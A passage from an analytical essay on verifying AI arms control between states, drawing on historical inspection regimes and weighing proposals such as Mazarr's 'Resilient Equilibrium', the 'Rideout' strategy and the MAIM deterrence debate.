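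Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Iraq before 2003. Jelnov and colleagues explained Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors partly by his wish to seem armed, but Coe and Vaynman think he feared for his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the Iraqi office responsible for concealing weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security.

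The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, because spies could count battleships under construction. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain also refused inspections that might have shown how small its stocks of war material had become.

AI data centres are large and easy to find, but an outsider cannot see what their chips are doing. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI and both will be part of almost everything else a state does. An inspector looking for one forbidden system could therefore learn about many others. This is a strong objection to a ban on military AI, but a weaker one to a cap on all very large training runs, because inspectors would only have to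 measure a run's size.

Good equipment can let inspectors check compliance while learning little else. In the early 1980s, American negotiators demanded access to any Soviet missile site at any time, until their own government decided it could not accept the same inspections at home. They later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would reveal little beyond whether a departing missile was of a banned type. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. AI chips might similarly limit what inspectors learn if they reported how much training they had done without revealing the method.

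In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records. Daley warns that AI tools good enough to find cheating in those records could also extract more secrets from them. The leading state might refuse anyway if it expected a lasting advantage from finishing first, because giving its rival advance notice would give away part of that advantage.

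Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to limit how states use AI, as restraint does, than to limit what they possess. They acknowledge the drawback that other states can respond only after the damage is done. A state can still respond after an ordinary cyberattack, but it may be unable to respond after losing its nuclear deterrent.

### Mutual restraint or riding it out

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, reversing MAIM's threat. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep pace in AI, and make its society and data centres harder to disrupt. Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium" and compares it to the Cold War, when both superpowers had secure second-strike forces.

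Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. The timing makes this harder, because the excluded state would have to keep its promise while it could still stop the project, but the leading state would not have to keep its own until the project was finished. If the leading state then broke its word, the excluded state would have given up its best chance to act.

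Two parts of the proposal also conflict. Mazarr wants governments to know as much as possible about foreign AI programmes but also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of their own. If two rivals followed this advice, each might know less about the other than it does now, making mistaken attacks more likely. This problem would be less serious if superintelligence arrived unevenly, through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, because no single missed step would be fatal.

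The "Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, which relies on resilience and countermeasures, requires less trust. For a leading state, such preparations mostly lower *s*, the chance that sabotage works, and leave the excluded state as afraid as before. The strategy might do more for peace if the excluded state adopted it too. Missile submarines that the leading state's AI could not find would raise *a*, the chance of an offset, and in the standard example a chance above 20 per cent makes waiting the better choice. The leading state could help by not trying to track those submarines, but it would have to persuade the excluded state that it had stopped.

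Hendrycks and Khoja reject this approach because, they argue, no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately. Which side is right depends on how likely the excluded state thinks it is to be dominated. If it puts the chance at 15 per cent, fairly modest measures could bring that below the 12 per cent threshold. If it puts the chance at 90 per cent, the leading state would have to remove almost all of the danger. Promises and laws could hardly do that, and nobody has yet built the locks or agreed on the forfeits that might.
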